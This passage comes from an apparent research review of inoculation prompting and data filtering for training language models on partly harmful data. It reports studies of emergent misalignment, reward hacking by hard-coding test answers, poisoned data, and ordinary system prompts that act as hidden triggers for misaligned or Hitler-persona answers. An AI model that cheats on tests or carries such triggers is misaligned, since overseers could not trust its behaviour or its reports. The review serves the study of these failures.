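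That may be too encouraging for realistic systems. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The misbehavior disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that clean data made poisoned data more effective, and that the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones but lacked the attacker's trigger.

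### Asking for the bad behavior during training

Two groups published the same idea in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. The developer keeps the harmful examples but adds an instruction to produce the harmful behavior, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the method on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example. When tested without the instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English.

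The instruction is a label in the model's input, much like the marker for bad examples in conditional training, but the model doesn't have to learn what it means, as it would with a new marker. The developer also doesn't have to label each example individually, because one description of the problem can cover the whole dataset.

The gradients from the section on labeled negatives explain why this should work. When a model imitates a token it gives probability p, training raises that token's logit with a push of 1 − p. Suppose a model would write a certain insecure line of code 1% of the time. Training on that line gives a push of 0.99. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 80%, the push is only 0.2, so training should do less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. An instruction to speak Spanish doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the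 model still learns to use them at full strength.

Several experiments support this account. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. They found that instructions that relied on one of these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. A dummy instruction that was worded much like a successful one but didn't mention the bad behavior failed.

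In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behavior before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

One of their results doesn't fit well with the idea that inoculation works by making the model likely to cheat before training. They trained a base model, which had no training in following instructions, on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. None of the instructions made the model cheat before this training, yet inoculation still reduced cheating afterward. Instructions on unrelated subjects did much worse, so the meaning of the instructions mattered in some other way.

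### How well inoculation works

For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It nearly eliminated the broad misbehavior caused by training on three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Training on the third makes a model misaligned even though its answers are harmless, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

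Inoculation stopped the harm from spreading to other subjects, but the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction described malice rather than bad code. A developer who wants to prevent the insecure code as well as the spread would need to describe bad code in the instruction along with malice.

Of the experiments covered here, the one by Wichers and colleagues used data most like the mixed data in this report. They trained a model on 24,000 persuasive and abusive replies that people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. Training with four of the five inoculation instructions made the model less abusive than ordinary training followed by a safety instruction at test time. Those four instructions also made it slightly more persuasive, though the judge may simply have rated polite replies higher.

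The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than asking for a harassing response, and asking for a response that would trigger a moderation system didn't work. In a math task where the model learned to flatter users, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

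Preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that inoculation prevents less of the bad behavior in longer training runs, perhaps because training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked.

### When the instruction becomes a trigger

An instruction to be evil will presumably cause bad behavior, but a developer can avoid using it. It is more worrying if harmless instructions also cause bad behavior, because businesses write their own system prompts and can't know which words to avoid.

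Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction and found that other system prompts could still elicit misaligned answers. "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" did so, but not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Across their experiments on inoculated insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers was as high as 31%.

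The researchers saw stranger triggers with a dataset of 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 used an unusual answer format. When a question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models rarely or never gave that name without a system prompt.

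When the inoculation instruction was restored, nearly all answers named Hitler, so the labeled behavior was stronger than it would have been without the label. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the behavior, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. Under the same prompt, some models showed the behavior 0% of the time and others 90%. With a second inoculation instruction, only prompts very close to that instruction triggered the behavior.

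Using a made-up word as the label doesn't solve this either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token to mark quarantined behavior. The model's misalignment score on unfamiliar kinds of question was 0.17 by default, but rose to 0.37 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, 0.33 when it mentioned simulation and 0.27 when it mentioned a sandbox. A developer might use any of these words in an ordinary system prompt for testing software.

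### Data from the model itself

After inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave fewer misaligned answers if it had been trained on its own wrong answers rather than another model's. Dubiński and colleagues had it write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then fine-tuned it on them, with the same instruction in both steps. When they restored the instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Similar and opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned answers. The approach did not help Qwen3-32B.

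This remedy can't be used on raw human data, because the model didn't write it. A developer could have the model rewrite the examples in its own words, but would then no longer be training on what people wrote.

Including the reasoning behind each answer may also help. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had a misalignment rate under the original instruction of 18.4% after training on data without reasoning and 3.1% after training on a new dataset with it. The reasoning itself probably explains only a small part of that drop, because the rate was 6.3% when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the new dataset and kept only the final answers.

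### Clean examples under ordinary prompts

Ordinary inoculation includes no examples of how the model should behave without the inoculation instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds them with a method called stratified inoculation. The method pairs a small set of almost certainly clean examples with many different ordinary prompts and adds the inoculation instruction to everything else. It also repeats the clean examples, so that they make up 25% of the training despite being only 5% of the data.

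The resulting method is close to conditional training, but it uses sentences instead of markers. Maini and colleagues similarly added harm tags during fine-tuning, but here the clean examples also have their own prompts.

They tested it where filtering should be at its worst. In 95% of the training examples, a useful habit and a harmful one appeared in the same answer, such as good technical vocabulary in reckless financial advice. Deleting those answers leaves about 250 clean examples in most of the tests. These are averages over the three tests with dangerous advice, on finance, medicine and extreme sports. The first three columns are scores from 0 to 100, and the last is the percentage of misaligned answers to unrelated questions:

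| Treatment | Useful habit | Harmful advice, usual prompt | Harmful advice, other prompts | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 38.2 | 15.7 | – | 4.8% |
| Plain training | 86.1 | 88.8 | – | 56.6% |
| Filtering, one pass | 47.3 | 28.5 | 27.4 | – |
| Filtering, repeated about 20 times | 76.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 | – |
| Inoculation | 82.5 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 22.9% |
| Stratified inoculation | 84.4 | 20.9 | 30.0 | 8.4% |
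| A full-size clean dataset | 84.0 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 11.0% |

The "other prompts" don't ask for harmful advice, but some resemble the inoculation instruction or share words with it.

Ordinary inoculation cut broad misalignment by more than half but barely reduced the harmful advice itself. Stratified inoculation did far better, and under the usual prompt its results were close to those from training on a full-size clean dataset. Under other prompts, the model gave more harmful advice, especially in finance, where harmful advice scored 28.6, compared with 3.9 for the full clean dataset.

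Filtering did better than the design would suggest. It repeated the 5% of clean examples to match the amount of training in the other methods. It was as safe as stratified inoculation under the usual prompt and safer under the other prompts, and it kept most of the useful habit. But so much repetition can damage a model. On finance, 287 of 600 answers were too garbled to grade, so the low harm scores leave out nearly half of that model's output.

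Harmful examples mistakenly included in the clean set made the harm leak much more, while clean examples that wrongly got the inoculation instruction did little damage. A developer can therefore use a very strict classifier and add the instruction to every doubtful example. However, the errors in this test were random, unlike those of real classifiers.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar pattern on sports advice. For one model, ordinary inoculation cut leakage from 0.89 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model retained only 19% of the wanted behavior, compared with 90% without inoculation. With the stratified version, leakage was 0.14 and the model retained 96% of the wanted behavior.

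The model still behaves harmfully when a user asks it to. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this risk by making the instruction work only with a secret password, which the developer can remove from users' messages. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) applies a related idea to dangerous biology, training a model to answer hazardous questions after a special token and refuse them without it. Both methods require the developer to control what reaches the model, which is impossible once the weights are public.

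### What companies use

Anthropic uses inoculation in training Claude, according to the 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. That was in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, including its reasoning. Those are the conditions under which Dubiński and colleagues found smaller leaks. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead rewrote finished attempts to include the instruction and trained a model to imitate them, misalignment returned, especially in agent tasks. Imitating human data is more like this second case, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that inoculation would work as well there.

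The OpenAI researchers recommend that developers prioritize checking the correctness of data near the end of training, which is closer to filtering.

Nobody seems to have compared filtering, graded weights and inoculation on the same fine-tuning data. *Shape it Up!* leaves out inoculation, and Dymkiewicz and colleagues leave out graded weights. *Shape it Up!* also doesn't test for misbehavior that appears only with cues like the Python template, so its weighted models could have the same hidden problem as the diluted ones.
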